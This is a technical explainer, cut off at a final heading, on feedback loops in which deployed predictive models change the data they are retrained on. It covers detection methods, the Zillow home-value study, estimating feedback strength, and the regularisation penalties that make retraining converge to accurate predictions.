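The method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern. Suppose a lender divides applicants into a high-income band and a low-income band. It approves the high band and rejects the low one for the first 1,000 applicants, then swaps the decisions after every 1,000. Plotted by time and income, the approvals form a checkerboard. If approvals attract applicants, each band should grow while the lender approves it and stop growing after the swap. A general rise in incomes would be unlikely to follow this schedule.

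Finally, the method compares the first and last 100 cases of each period. It calculates how each class's share changed when the pattern predicted that class correctly and when it did so incorrectly. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which a source became more likely to produce further cases whenever it received a particular prediction. Longer periods between swaps made feedback easier to detect, because it had more time to build up. Sudden outside changes had little effect on detection unless they came more often than the swaps. The method also worked in most runs with gradual drift, but it can fail if a cluster of cases happens to move from one band to the other within a period, because this looks the same as feedback.

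Without feedback, the method raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. The paper describes this as a low rate, but 20% is high for tests at a 1% significance level. A team using the method should first run it on data without feedback to measure its false alarm rate.

How well the standard detectors worked depended on what they monitored. ADWIN, which tracked the inputs in these tests, detected all but the weakest feedback when paired with a simple classifier, and did better than CheckerBoard. But it would have raised the same alarm for outside drift. DDM, which signals drift when prediction errors rise, never detected the feedback because the loop made the classifier's errors fall in these simulations, as happens on a property website whose users follow its estimates.

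CheckerBoard has to run early. In one experiment, detection became noticeably less reliable when only a quarter of the cases went to an ordinary classifier and the rest to the checkerboard, because the classifier soon pushed the data into a stable state with no further drift to detect. A lender could therefore start with the checkerboard alone and gradually hand over to the model.

The researchers also planted feedback in three real data sets. Detection was nearly perfect for drinking-water quality and loan approvals, except at the weakest setting. It failed completely on credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on feedback that arose naturally, and using it requires deliberately making wrong predictions. It also detects only whether a feedback loop exists, so a team would still have to estimate β before choosing a penalty.

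### Algorithm updates as natural experiments

Outsiders usually cannot randomise a company's predictions, but they can sometimes use changes the company makes for its own reasons. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, by Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu, does this with Zillow's home-value estimates. The researchers recorded the web pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They needed these records because Zillow's chart of a home's past estimates applies the current algorithm to old data, so it can differ from what people saw at the time.

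Simply comparing estimates with prices would be misleading, because both reflect a home's quality. A renovation missing from Zillow's data may also raise a home's price. Fu, Jin and Liu therefore used three updates to Zillow's algorithm, in April, June and October 2019. Each update changed how the algorithm valued features such as floor area or roof type, so a home's estimate could jump even though the home hadn't changed. Economists call such an outside source of variation an instrument.

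The researchers first predicted each home's estimate from its features, allowing the weight of each feature to change after every update. They then related prices to these predicted estimates, controlling for the features themselves, the neighbourhood and the state of each city's market. For example, if an update raised the estimates of brick houses by 2% overnight, they would look for a rise in the prices of newly listed brick houses. This works only if buyers and sellers did not happen to change how they valued brick in the same way at the same time. That is most plausible close to an update, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only homes from about a month on either side.

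| Effect of a 1% higher estimate | Period | Effect | Standard error | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the listing price | 2019 | 0.733% | 0.043 | 17,364 |
| On the listing price | Around the updates | 0.579% | 0.048 | 10,492 |
| On the sale price, given the listing price | 2019 | 0.081% | 0.039 | 1,059 |
| On the sale price, given the listing price | Around the updates | 0.097% | 0.045 | 556 |

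The effect on listing prices is large and well measured, although the narrower period suggests that it may be nearer 0.6 than 0.7. The effect on sale prices is much less certain. When Fu, Jin and Liu left out the June update, the estimate fell to 0.054% with a standard error of 0.068, so the true effect could well be zero.

The figure of 0.081 also understates the estimate's total influence on sale prices. It comes from comparing homes with the same listing price, so it leaves out any effect the estimate has on the sale price through the listing price. It is therefore hard to compare directly with Malik and Manzoor's figure of about 15% for sellers' average reliance on the estimate.

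### Why disturbances fade when effects are below one

Zillow feeds listing and sale prices back into its estimates of similar homes. An estimate that is too high could raise one home's price, which would raise the estimates of its neighbours and then their prices. Whether the error grows depends on how much of it carries over each time around this loop.

Suppose every estimate is 20% too high. At the measured effects, listing prices rise by about 14.7% and sale prices by 1.6%. If the next estimates average the two in equal parts, they are about 8.1% too high. The following round is 3.3% too high, and the one after that 1.3%. Even if Zillow used only listing prices, the error would shrink by about a quarter each round. The error shrinks towards zero when the product of the effects around the loop is below one in size, just as retraining on the video platform settles when the size of β is below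 one. Effects below one at every stage guarantee this, but they aren't necessary. An effect of 1.2 at one stage and 0.5 at the next would still leave only 60% of the error after each round.

Fu, Jin and Liu simulated the process with 10,000 similar homes that would each sell for 100 if there were no estimate. After 20 weeks they raised the estimates by random amounts that averaged 20% across homes. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. Random errors that averaged zero had no noticeable effect on average prices, because the algorithm averaged over similar homes and errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

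The simulation keeps people's reliance on the estimate constant. In Malik and Manzoor's model, sellers rely on it more as its reported accuracy improves, so an effect that is safely below one today could grow. The Zillow result therefore describes the loop in 2019, and a platform would need to repeat the measurement from time to time.

### The pandemic check

Fu, Jin and Liu used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether real disturbances fade too. They looked at homes listed in the month before the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 that had no buyer until after that date. The sellers had set their prices before the shock, so an unusual gap between the listing price and the sale price would reflect how buyers in that area had reacted.

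The researchers calculated the ratio of sale price to listing price and removed the part that the features of the home and its zip code could explain. To get the local shock for each zip code, they then subtracted the same measure for 2019, so that an area where homes always sold above the listing price would not count as having had one. They compared zip codes where the shock was above one percentage point with those where it was below minus one, and followed homes listed there later in the year. A loop that amplified errors would have widened the price gap between the two groups over time.

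| Homes listed in 2020 | Gap in listing prices | Gap in sale prices |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| July–August | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 2.3% | −2.7% |

The gaps first grew and then shrank, and by autumn none of them was statistically significant. This is evidence against a strong runaway loop, but weaker evidence that the disturbance disappeared, because the standard errors are about two to three percentage points. The gap in Zillow's estimates just before listing was 5.6% at the start of the year and still 4.0% at the end, though no longer significant.

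The researchers note that lasting changes in local demand would have kept the gaps open, so they cannot explain the narrowing. But a temporary change in demand would have faded even if Zillow's estimates had no influence. The check therefore supports the conclusion that errors do not snowball, but it does not provide a separate estimate of β.

### Comparing successive models

A platform that retrains regularly may be able to calculate β from the models it already has. Hardt shows that three successive predictions are enough if nothing else changes. Without a penalty, two consecutive rounds of retraining give

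f(t+1) = αf\* + βf(t)

f(t+2) = αf\* + βf(t+1)

The stable part αf\* is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one subtracts the first from the second:

f(t+2) − f(t+1) = β × [f(t+1) − f(t)]

The ratio of two consecutive changes in the prediction is therefore β. For the video whose predictions were 1, 2.5 and 4.75 minutes, the changes are 1.5 and 2.25, and 2.25/1.5 = 1.5, which is the feedback strength in that example. The platform can then recover the stable part as 2.5 − 1.5 × 1 = 1 minute.

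This works even when predictions are running away, so the platform doesn't have to wait for them to settle or hit a limit. If β is below one, the platform can calculate the stable point and move straight to it. With β = 0.5, the first three predictions of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 minutes are enough to calculate the stable point of two minutes. If the platform already uses a penalty, it has to correct the ratio for the penalty's effect.

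With many videos, Hardt combines the changes in one formula, which amounts to the slope of a regression of the second changes on the first. If β differs between videos, the slope is an average that can hide a few videos with strong feedback. The platform can instead calculate a separate ratio for each video whose prediction has changed, though chance affects each ratio more.

The method fails when the environment changes during retraining. Suppose predictions have no effect at all, but a video is becoming more popular, so that visitors would watch it for 1 minute in one round, 2.5 in the next and 4.75 in the one after. Retraining produces exactly the same three predictions as before, and the ratio is again 1.5 although β is zero. If the feedback strength stays constant but the stable part changes, the calculation gives

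ratio = β + (change in the stable part) / (first change in the prediction)

The error is largest when retraining has almost settled, because the first change is then very small. With β = 0.5, the prediction in the earlier example rose from 1.875 to 1.9375 minutes in the fifth round, a change of 0.0625. If the video's underlying watch time then grew by 0.05 minutes, the ratio would be 1.3 instead of 0.5, and the platform would mistake a stable loop for a runaway one. Changes in β from round to round, perhaps because visitors come to trust the recommendations more, add further error.

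Limited data cause a similar problem. If individual watch times vary by five minutes, an average over 10,000 views is typically off by 0.05 minutes, which is as large as the drift in this example. Early rounds are therefore better to use, because the predictions are still moving a lot. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) works out how sampling error spreads through a series of retrained models, and gives confidence regions for the stable point that account for unfinished retraining.

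Extra rounds can help if the drift follows a simple pattern. If the stable part grows by the same amount in every round, that amount cancels when the platform subtracts one change in the predictions from the next. For example, with β = 0.5 and a stable part of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 minutes, retraining from zero gives predictions of 0, 1, 1.6 and 2. The changes are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and their simple ratios are 0.6 and 0.67, which are both too high. But the changes fall by 0.4 and then by 0.2, and the ratio of these two falls is 0.5, which equals β.

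Real drift is rarely so regular, and three or four models are too few to tell whether it is. A platform that suspects drift can add random noise to some of its predictions in the same rounds. Growing popularity lengthens watch times both for videos whose predictions were raised and for those whose predictions were lowered, so it does not bias the difference between the two groups.

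## How large a penalty makes retraining settle

Hardt's penalty adds δf² to the squared error, and its effect is to divide every new prediction by 1 + δ. Suppose visitors watch a video for m minutes on average under the current model. Penalised training picks the prediction a that minimises

(a − m)² + δa²

The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Since m = αf\* + βf(t), the update becomes

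f(t+1) = (αf\* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

With a penalty of δ, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by β/(1 + δ) instead of β. Retraining settles when this ratio has an absolute value below one, so any δ above |β| − 1 is enough. A platform with |β| below one needs no penalty, and one with β = 1.5 needs a δ above 0.5.

| Penalty δ | Contraction ratio at β = 1.5 | Rounds to close 99% of the distance |
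|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Never settles |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 5 |

With a penalty just above the minimum, retraining settles in theory but takes a long time. At δ = 0.6, a platform retraining monthly would take six years to settle. Hardt suggests δ = 2β as a safe choice for positive feedback, because the ratio β/(1 + 2β) is then below one half however strong the feedback is. However, a larger penalty also lowers the predictions at which retraining settles.

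If β differs between videos, the same calculation applies to each video separately, and the video with the strongest feedback determines the minimum penalty. If β also changes from round to round, the effect of the starting point still fades as long as the penalty keeps every ratio below some fixed number less than one. The predictions may never settle, though. For instance, if the feedback or the videos' popularity is seasonal, the predictions end up in a repeating cycle.

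Looking at videos one at a time can be misleading, because they can also affect each other. Suppose there are two videos, and raising the prediction for either one by a minute adds a minute to its own watch time and takes half a minute from the other's. Raising both predictions by a minute then adds only half a minute to each watch time. But raising one and lowering the other by a minute moves each watch time by a minute and a half, so the difference between the two videos grows as if β were 1.5. Hardt's general condition replaces β with a matrix of these effects and requires 1 + δ to exceed the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 1.5 in this example.

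### Recovering β when a penalty is in place

A team that already uses a penalty can easily underestimate its feedback. With β = 1.5 and δ = 1, the predictions for the one-minute video start at 0, 0.5 and 0.875, so the changes are 0.5 and 0.375, a ratio of 0.75. If the team mistook this ratio for the feedback strength, it might conclude that retraining would settle without the penalty and drop it to get more accurate predictions. The predictions would then grow without limit.

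With a penalty, the ratio of successive changes equals β/(1 + δ), so the team has to multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get β. Here, β = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The stable part needs the same correction and is (1 + δ) × (0.5 − 0.75 × 0) = 1 minute.

### Penalising the predictions or the weights

Most software penalises a model's weights rather than its predictions. The two penalties are equivalent up to a change of scale when the model has one input, but they differ when it has several.

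Take a linear model with one input x, which averages zero and has variance v. The prediction is wx, where w is the weight, and the average outcome is (a + βw)x, where a is the stable part. If the platform adds λw² to the average squared error, the best new weight is

w(t+1) = [v / (v + λ)] × (a + βw(t))

The contraction ratio is therefore βv/(v + λ), and for positive feedback it is below one when λ is above v(β − 1). A penalty on the prediction instead adds δ(wx)², which averages δvw². The variance v then appears in every term and cancels, leaving the earlier ratio β/(1 + δ). A weight penalty of λ is therefore equivalent to a prediction penalty of λ/v, so the same λ has less effect when the variance is high.

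With several inputs, the same formula holds for each of the data's principal directions, which are combinations of inputs that vary independently. For β = 1.5, λ must be above 0.5 for a direction with variance 1 and above 5 for one with variance 10.

| Weight penalty λ | Contraction ratio, variance 1 | Contraction ratio, variance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

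At λ = 1, the weights settle in the low-variance direction but diverge in the high-variance direction, which usually matters more for the predictions. At λ = 6, they settle in both directions, but each fit divides the low-variance weight by seven, far more than is needed to control the feedback.

Putting all inputs on the same scale only partly evens out the minimum λ across directions. Two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 still have variance 1.9 in the direction where they rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The minimum λ is 0.95 for the first direction and 0.05 for the second.

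These thresholds apply when the training objective uses the average squared error. Ordinary ridge regression uses the sum, so the threshold grows with the number of records. With a million records, λ must exceed five million for a direction of variance 10. If a team chose its λ years ago to suppress noise in a small data set that has since grown, that λ probably gives almost no protection against feedback now.

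Another advantage of the prediction penalty is that the update stays the same when deployment changes the variance of the inputs, for example by attracting a different audience. The update does change under a weight penalty, so the ratios in the table hold only while the variances stay the same.

### The general condition for convergence

These formulas rely on squared error and on outcomes that respond linearly. The 2020 convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not. It needs three quantities:

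- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' weights differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between two data sets is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the records to turn one set into the other.
- The smoothness L limits how much the slope of the training objective changes when a record changes by one unit.
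- The curvature γ is the least amount by which that slope changes when the model's weights move by one unit. An objective with high curvature has a sharp minimum, and one with zero curvature can have a flat bottom.

Retraining converges to a unique stable point if εL < γ, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εL/γ.

The proof compares what happens after deploying two models, θ and θ′, whose weights are a distance d apart. Their data sets differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two training objectives differ by at most Lεd at any given point. At the model that best fits the data from θ′, the slope is zero on that data, so it is at most Lεd on the data from θ. Since the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, the best fit to the data from θ is at most Lεd/γ away. After retraining, the two models are therefore at most (εL/γ)d apart. If εL/γ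 is less than 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any start.

The watch-time example is a special case. Halving the squared error doesn't change the best fit, and the slope of ½(y − f)² is f − y, so L and γ are both 1. The sensitivity is |β|, so the condition is |β| < 1.

A ridge term of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights adds λ to the curvature. It doesn't involve the data, so it leaves the relevant smoothness unchanged, and the condition becomes

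εL < γ + λ

A λ above εL − γ is therefore enough. In the watch-time example this means a λ above |β| − 1, the same minimum as before.

Perdomo and colleagues' own result about ridge terms is more restrictive. They define the smoothness L to include how the slope changes with the weights, so their penalty raises L as well as γ, and their guarantee requires ε < 1 however large the penalty. But their proof of the main theorem uses only how the slope changes with the data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) states the theorem with that narrower definition, under which a large enough penalty can offset any finite sensitivity ε. To calculate a safe λ, a team still needs finite values for L and ε. For a linear model whose inputs respond to deployment, L grows with the size of the weights, so the team has to limit the weights first.

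The condition is also conservative, because it allows for the worst way the data could shift. Suppose deployment makes watch times more scattered without changing their average. The data have shifted, so ε is positive and could be large. But a least-squares model depends only on the average, so it settles after one round without needing a λ calculated from ε.

### What happens when an assumption fails

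Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. It may still converge, but for each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the assumption fails and retraining does not converge.

If the training objective has no curvature, even a tiny amount of feedback can make retraining oscillate forever. In one example, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the objective to minimise is yθ, and the outcome y is εθ, where ε is the strength of the feedback. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive too, and retraining picks the lowest allowed value, −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining picks 1, and the one after picks −1 again. This happens whether ε is 0.001 or 0.9. Adding (λ/2)θ² to the objective turns the update into −(ε/λ)θ, which settles for any λ above ε, so when ε is 0.001, a λ just above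 0.001 is enough.

This case matters in practice because common objectives can lack curvature. A single record cannot determine two weights, so the squared error on one record is flat in some direction. The theorem as stated requires curvature on every record, which a ridge term supplies. However, the proof uses only the curvature averaged over the data, and with squared error, a varied enough data set provides this without a penalty.

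The example without smoothness uses the objective C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. Its first term has a kink where the slope drops suddenly to zero, so moving θ past that point no longer lowers that term. With ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 30, retraining from θ = 2 jumps to −5, then back to 2, and keeps alternating. Each retraining overshoots because the kink's position depends on the data. Raising the curvature γ stops the oscillation for a given C, but a larger C brings it back.

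If the sensitivity is too high, predictions diverge, as they do for the video with β = 1.5. Perdomo and colleagues use essentially the same example to show that no weaker condition on εL is enough in general.

No finite ε exists if outcomes jump when a prediction crosses a threshold. In the earlier example, the outcome was 0 for predictions of at least a half and 1 for lower ones, so retraining switched the prediction between 1 and 0 forever. A prediction penalty with δ above 1 stops the switching. With δ = 1.5, a prediction of 0.4 leads to an outcome of 1, and the best penalised fit to that outcome is 1/2.5 = 0.4. Retraining therefore settles, but the model forecasts 0.4 for something that happens every time.

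### Neural networks

The 2020 theorem does not cover neural networks, because their training error is not a bowl-shaped function of their weights. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different weights but identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring the distance between two models by their predictions, since people respond to those and never see the weights. Squared error has the required curvature as a function of the prediction, whatever kind of model produced it.

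In return, they need a stricter assumption about the data. They measure changes in the data by the χ² divergence, which compares how common each kind of record is under two models. It becomes infinite if one model leads to records that never occur under the other. So the result suits feedback that changes how common existing kinds of cases are, but not feedback that creates new kinds. The stricter measure is necessary, because with the earth mover's distance they construct a case where retraining oscillates however small the sensitivity is.

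The contraction ratio is √(Cε)M/γ, where ε is the sensitivity measured by χ² divergence, M is the steepest slope of the error as a function of the prediction, and C limits how much rarer deployment can make any kind of case. Retraining converges to unique predictions if this ratio is below one and averaging the predictions of any two allowed models gives the predictions of another allowed model.

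Real networks of a fixed size generally fail this last condition. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for these networks under squared error. If the ratio is below one half, retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. This neighbourhood is smaller the better the network can approximate the ideal fit. The conference proceedings version did not make this distinction, and Mofakhami and colleagues attached an erratum that refers readers to the corrected theorem.

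The guarantee covers only fairly weak feedback. In the paper's main example, a lender rejects applicants with a probability that rises with their predicted risk, and rejected applicants try again with changed details. For a neural network, the theorem applies only if every applicant has more than a two-thirds chance of rejection, since the predictions then have little room to differ. The simulated networks converged in this range.

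Penalising predictions widens the range of conditions under which retraining settles. Adding δ/2 times the squared prediction to half the squared error raises the curvature from 1 to 1 + δ. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a flexible model with this penalty never predicts more than 1/(1 + δ), and the steepest slope within that range of predictions stays at 1. The ratio therefore falls from √(Cε) to √(Cε)/(1 + δ), much as in the watch-time example. Weight decay, the usual penalty for neural networks, has no such guarantee because the theorem does not cover the weights.

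### Updating gradually instead of refitting

A team can also slow the loop down by moving the model only part of the way towards the new best fit. If it moves a fraction η of the way in each round, the update is

f(t+1) = f(t) + η × [αf\* + βf(t) − f(t)]

and the contraction ratio is 1 − η(1 − β). Whether this helps depends on the sign of the feedback.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a road. If it forecasts no delay, drivers crowd in and wait 20 minutes. Each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the wait by 1.5 minutes, so the feedback strength is −1.5. An app that refits fully forecasts 0, then 20, which empties the road, so it forecasts 0 again and keeps switching between the two. An app that moves a fifth of the way towards the refitted forecast each time forecasts 0, 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 minutes. Its contraction ratio is 0.5, and it settles at 8 minutes,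 where the forecast is correct. A penalty with δ above 0.5 would also stop the switching, but the forecasts would be too low.

When β is 1.5, gradual updating cannot replace a penalty. The ratio is 1.1 with η = 0.2 and 1.005 with η = 0.01. A smaller step makes the prediction move away from the stable point more slowly, but no step size stops it, because the best fit is always further from that point than the current model. With a prediction penalty, the ratio becomes 1 − η(1 + δ − β). For a small enough step, its absolute value is below one whenever β < 1 + δ. A team that updates gradually therefore needs a penalty only against self-fulfilling feedback, and δ must then be above β − 1.

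Hardt proves a version of this for stochastic gradient descent, in which the model takes a small step after every record. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the random errors from individual records die out, while constant steps leave the model scattered around the stable point. The proof requires the inputs to keep some minimum variance in every direction, a condition that full refitting does not need. Perdomo and colleagues proved an earlier result for gradient steps, but its condition is the same for positive and negative feedback and is much stricter. For half the squared error, it requires a feedback strength below 1/(2 + 3η), which is always below one half, even though the exact calculation allows any β below one.

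Keeping old data has a similar damping effect. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on both earlier and current data converges for a broader class of problems, and can converge faster than any guarantee for plain retraining allows. Suppose the navigation app gives equal weight to the last two rounds of data. Its forecasts swing above and below eight minutes, but over time the swings shrink by about 13% per round. When β is above one, old data only slow the growth, as small steps do.

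### What no-regret algorithms guarantee

All the results so far assume that the data change gradually with the model, but organisations often act on thresholds. Public schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a guarantee that requires no assumption about how people respond.

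Some algorithms update a model repeatedly as records arrive. The regret of such an algorithm is its total error over all rounds minus the total error of the best single model, chosen afterwards, on the same records. The algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round falls towards zero on any sequence of records, even if an opponent picks each record after seeing the current model. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is no-regret for convex objectives. Refitting on all past data is also no-regret if the objective has curvature.

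Suppose such an algorithm produces T models, and the organisation picks one of them at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable up to the average regret, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, no single model would have beaten its average error by more than regret/T. The proof uses the fact that the regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who reacts to the deployed models, so it also holds when the records depend on those models. Each record is a fair draw from the data produced by the model deployed in that round, so the random variation in individual records averages out over the rounds.

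The guarantee concerns a mixture because a stable single model may not exist. In the threshold example, any single prediction is wrong about the outcome it causes. Refitting on all past outcomes instead of the latest ones gives predictions of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. These approach 1/2, while the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. No fixed prediction does better than 1/2 on such data, so an organisation using the mixture has no reason to retrain. Even where stable single models exist, finding one can be computationally intractable if εL is above γ. This is a worst-case result, and the watch-time example has a simple formula for its stable point at every β except one.

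For objectives with curvature γ and slopes of at most G, refitting on all past data brings the expected gap to at most G²(ln T + 1)/(2γT) after T models. With half the squared error and predictions between 0 and 1, both constants are 1, so this bound is 0.028 after 100 models and 0.004 after 1,000. Without curvature, gradient descent still shrinks the gap, but only in proportion to 1/√T.

Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods naturally prevent runaway feedback. They do in the sense that the organisation ends up with no reason to change its models, but the theorem restricts the models to a bounded set, and the mixture of models can settle at the edge of that set. In the example of the ten-minute video with β = 1.5, if the platform refits on all past data, weighting every round equally, the prediction still climbs to ten minutes, though it takes 28 retraining rounds instead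 of five. The prediction is then stable but useless for ranking. A no-regret algorithm alone does not prevent this, but a penalty does.

### Reaching stability with fewer deployments

Each of the T models in a no-regret mixture has to go live, at least briefly. Under the bound above, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes about 4,700 deployments, and reaching 0.0001 takes about 60,000. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, as Farina and Perdomo point out in their September paper.

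The new method repeatedly cuts the set of possible models roughly in half and uses the data from each deployment to decide where to cut. For a convex objective and a model with d weights, it finds a stable mixture with a gap of g in about d × log(1/g) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total by ten or more. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when g is below 1/d.

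The improvement holds for small models, but the number of deployments grows with the number of weights, d. A credit-scoring model with ten weights might need a few dozen deployments, while a network with a million weights would need millions. For large models, the older gradient method may need fewer, because its bound does not depend directly on d.

The September paper also shows that if εL is at most γ, an organisation can avoid the randomness by averaging the weights of all the models in the mixture, which gives a single stable model. This requires a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, which the new method produces. Averaging works even when εL equals γ, where plain retraining can fail. The number of deployments does not rise as εL approaches γ, whereas plain retraining becomes very slow, taking 459 rounds to close 99% of the distance at a contraction ratio of 0.99. A team with a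 small model could therefore use a ridge penalty of just εL − γ, without the extra margin that plain retraining needs to settle in a reasonable time.

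## How large a penalty keeps predictions accurate

The smallest penalty that makes retraining settle can leave the predictions far too high. To find where penalised retraining settles, set the new prediction equal to the old one in the update f = (αf\* + βf)/(1 + δ) and solve for f. Hardt obtains

stable point = αf\* / (1 + δ − β)

The stable point equals αf\*, the average outcome in uninfluenced data, when δ = β, because the shrinkage from the penalty then exactly cancels the inflation from the feedback. For positive feedback, this penalty is always above β − 1, the minimum for predictions to settle, so a platform that knows β can make its predictions settle at the correct value. The table shows the one-minute video example with β = 1.5 and α = 1.

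| Penalty δ | Contraction ratio | Settled prediction (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.4 |

With δ = 0.6, retraining settles on a prediction ten times too high. With δ = 3, Hardt's safe choice of 2β, it settles quickly on a prediction 60% too low. In general, setting δ = 2β multiplies the accurate prediction by 1/(1 + β), so the model's prediction falls further below the accurate one as feedback gets stronger.

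A penalty can be useful even when retraining would converge without one. With β = 0.5 and no penalty, the platform rates the video at two minutes. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the rating to one minute and the contraction ratio from 0.5 to 0.33.

### Accurate about which outcome

The team running the platform cannot tell from its logs that δ = 1.5 is the accurate choice. A deployed prediction of one minute adds 1.5 minutes of watching, so visitors watch for 2.5 minutes and the platform records an error of 1.5 minutes. At any penalised stable point, the average outcome is 1 + δ times the prediction. A team that judged its models by recorded error would conclude that the penalty had made them worse, and might remove it.

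That recorded error matters if the platform needs to predict how long visitors will actually watch, for example to sell advertising. The right answer is then 2.5 minutes, which the platform can get by multiplying the deployed prediction by 1 + δ in its sales reports. If the platform wants to know how good the video is, the deployed prediction of one minute is already right.

The penalised model is also stable only while the penalty stays in place. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar finding for systems that learn which actions earn the most reward and that change their own environment once deployed. A large enough penalty makes retraining converge, but the resulting system is only approximately stable for the original objective.

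A platform might instead want the performative optimum, the model with the lowest error on the data that results from its use. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) derive the penalty that makes retraining reach this optimum when a prediction changes both the average outcome and its spread. Suppose that watch times would average one minute, with a standard deviation of one minute, if predictions had no influence. Suppose also that each predicted minute adds 0.5 minutes to the average and 0.1 minutes to the standard deviation.

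| What the platform wants | Penalty | Settled prediction | Actual average | Mean squared error on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The uninfluenced watch time | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.46 |
| The lowest error on its own data | 0.15 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| A forecast that comes true | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.44 |

Promoting the video makes its watch times harder to predict, so the optimal model promotes it less than the unpenalised stable model does. If m is the uninfluenced average, s₀ the uninfluenced standard deviation and s the amount that each predicted minute adds to it, the penalty for the optimum is

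δ = s × [sm + (1 − β)s₀] / [(1 − β)m − s·s₀]

This is zero when s is zero, because the stable model is then the same as the optimum. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that a team would need good estimates of these quantities to use the formula. From here on, an accurate prediction is one that matches data the model has not influenced.

### Misjudging the feedback strength

A platform has to set its penalty from an estimate of β. If it sets δ equal to the estimate, the settled prediction is the accurate one divided by 1 + (estimate − β). This factor depends only on the error in the estimate, so an error of 0.1 distorts the prediction as much when β = 0.5 as when β = 5.

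| Estimate minus true β | Settled prediction, as a multiple of the accurate one |
|---|---|
| −1 | Never settles |
| −0.9 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Underestimating β is much worse than overestimating it by the same amount, so a platform that is unsure of β should add a margin to its penalty. For example, suppose the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. For a video worth one minute, setting δ to the estimate gives a mean squared error of 0.56. Adding a margin of 0.4 cuts this to 0.12.

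A penalty that kept predictions accurate at launch can also become too small. If visitors come to trust the recommendations more and β rises from 1.5 to 2.2, a platform that keeps δ at 1.5 will make predictions more than three times too high.

### Rescaling the predictions after training

The platform can also choose a large penalty, let retraining settle quickly, and correct the scale afterwards. Since the settled prediction is αf\*/(1 + δ − β), multiplying it by 1 + δ − β recovers αf\*. With β = 1.5 and δ = 3, the settled prediction is 0.4 minutes, and multiplying it by 2.5 gives one minute.

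This method tolerates a poor estimate of β better than setting δ = β does. Suppose the platform believes β is 1 when it is 1.5. If it sets δ to 1, it rates the video at 2 minutes. If it sets δ to 3 and rescales, it multiplies 0.4 by 3 instead of by 2.5 and gets 1.2 minutes.

Hardt rescales to a different target, the stable point of the unpenalised objective, which also requires dividing by 1 − β. With β = 0.5 this gives two minutes, a forecast that would come true if the platform deployed it. With β = 1.5 it gives minus two minutes. Good videos then get negative predictions, and better videos get lower ones, so sorting by these predictions would put the worst videos first. When β is above one, αf\* is the more useful target.

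The platform should show visitors the penalised predictions and use the rescaled ones only for analysis, such as deciding which videos to pay for. If it shows the rescaled predictions in every round, visitors respond to the larger numbers, which undoes most of the penalty. Deploying predictions trained with δ = 3 and multiplied by 2.5 has the same effect as training with δ = 0.6, so the one-minute video climbs to ten minutes.

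### Negative feedback needs a negative penalty

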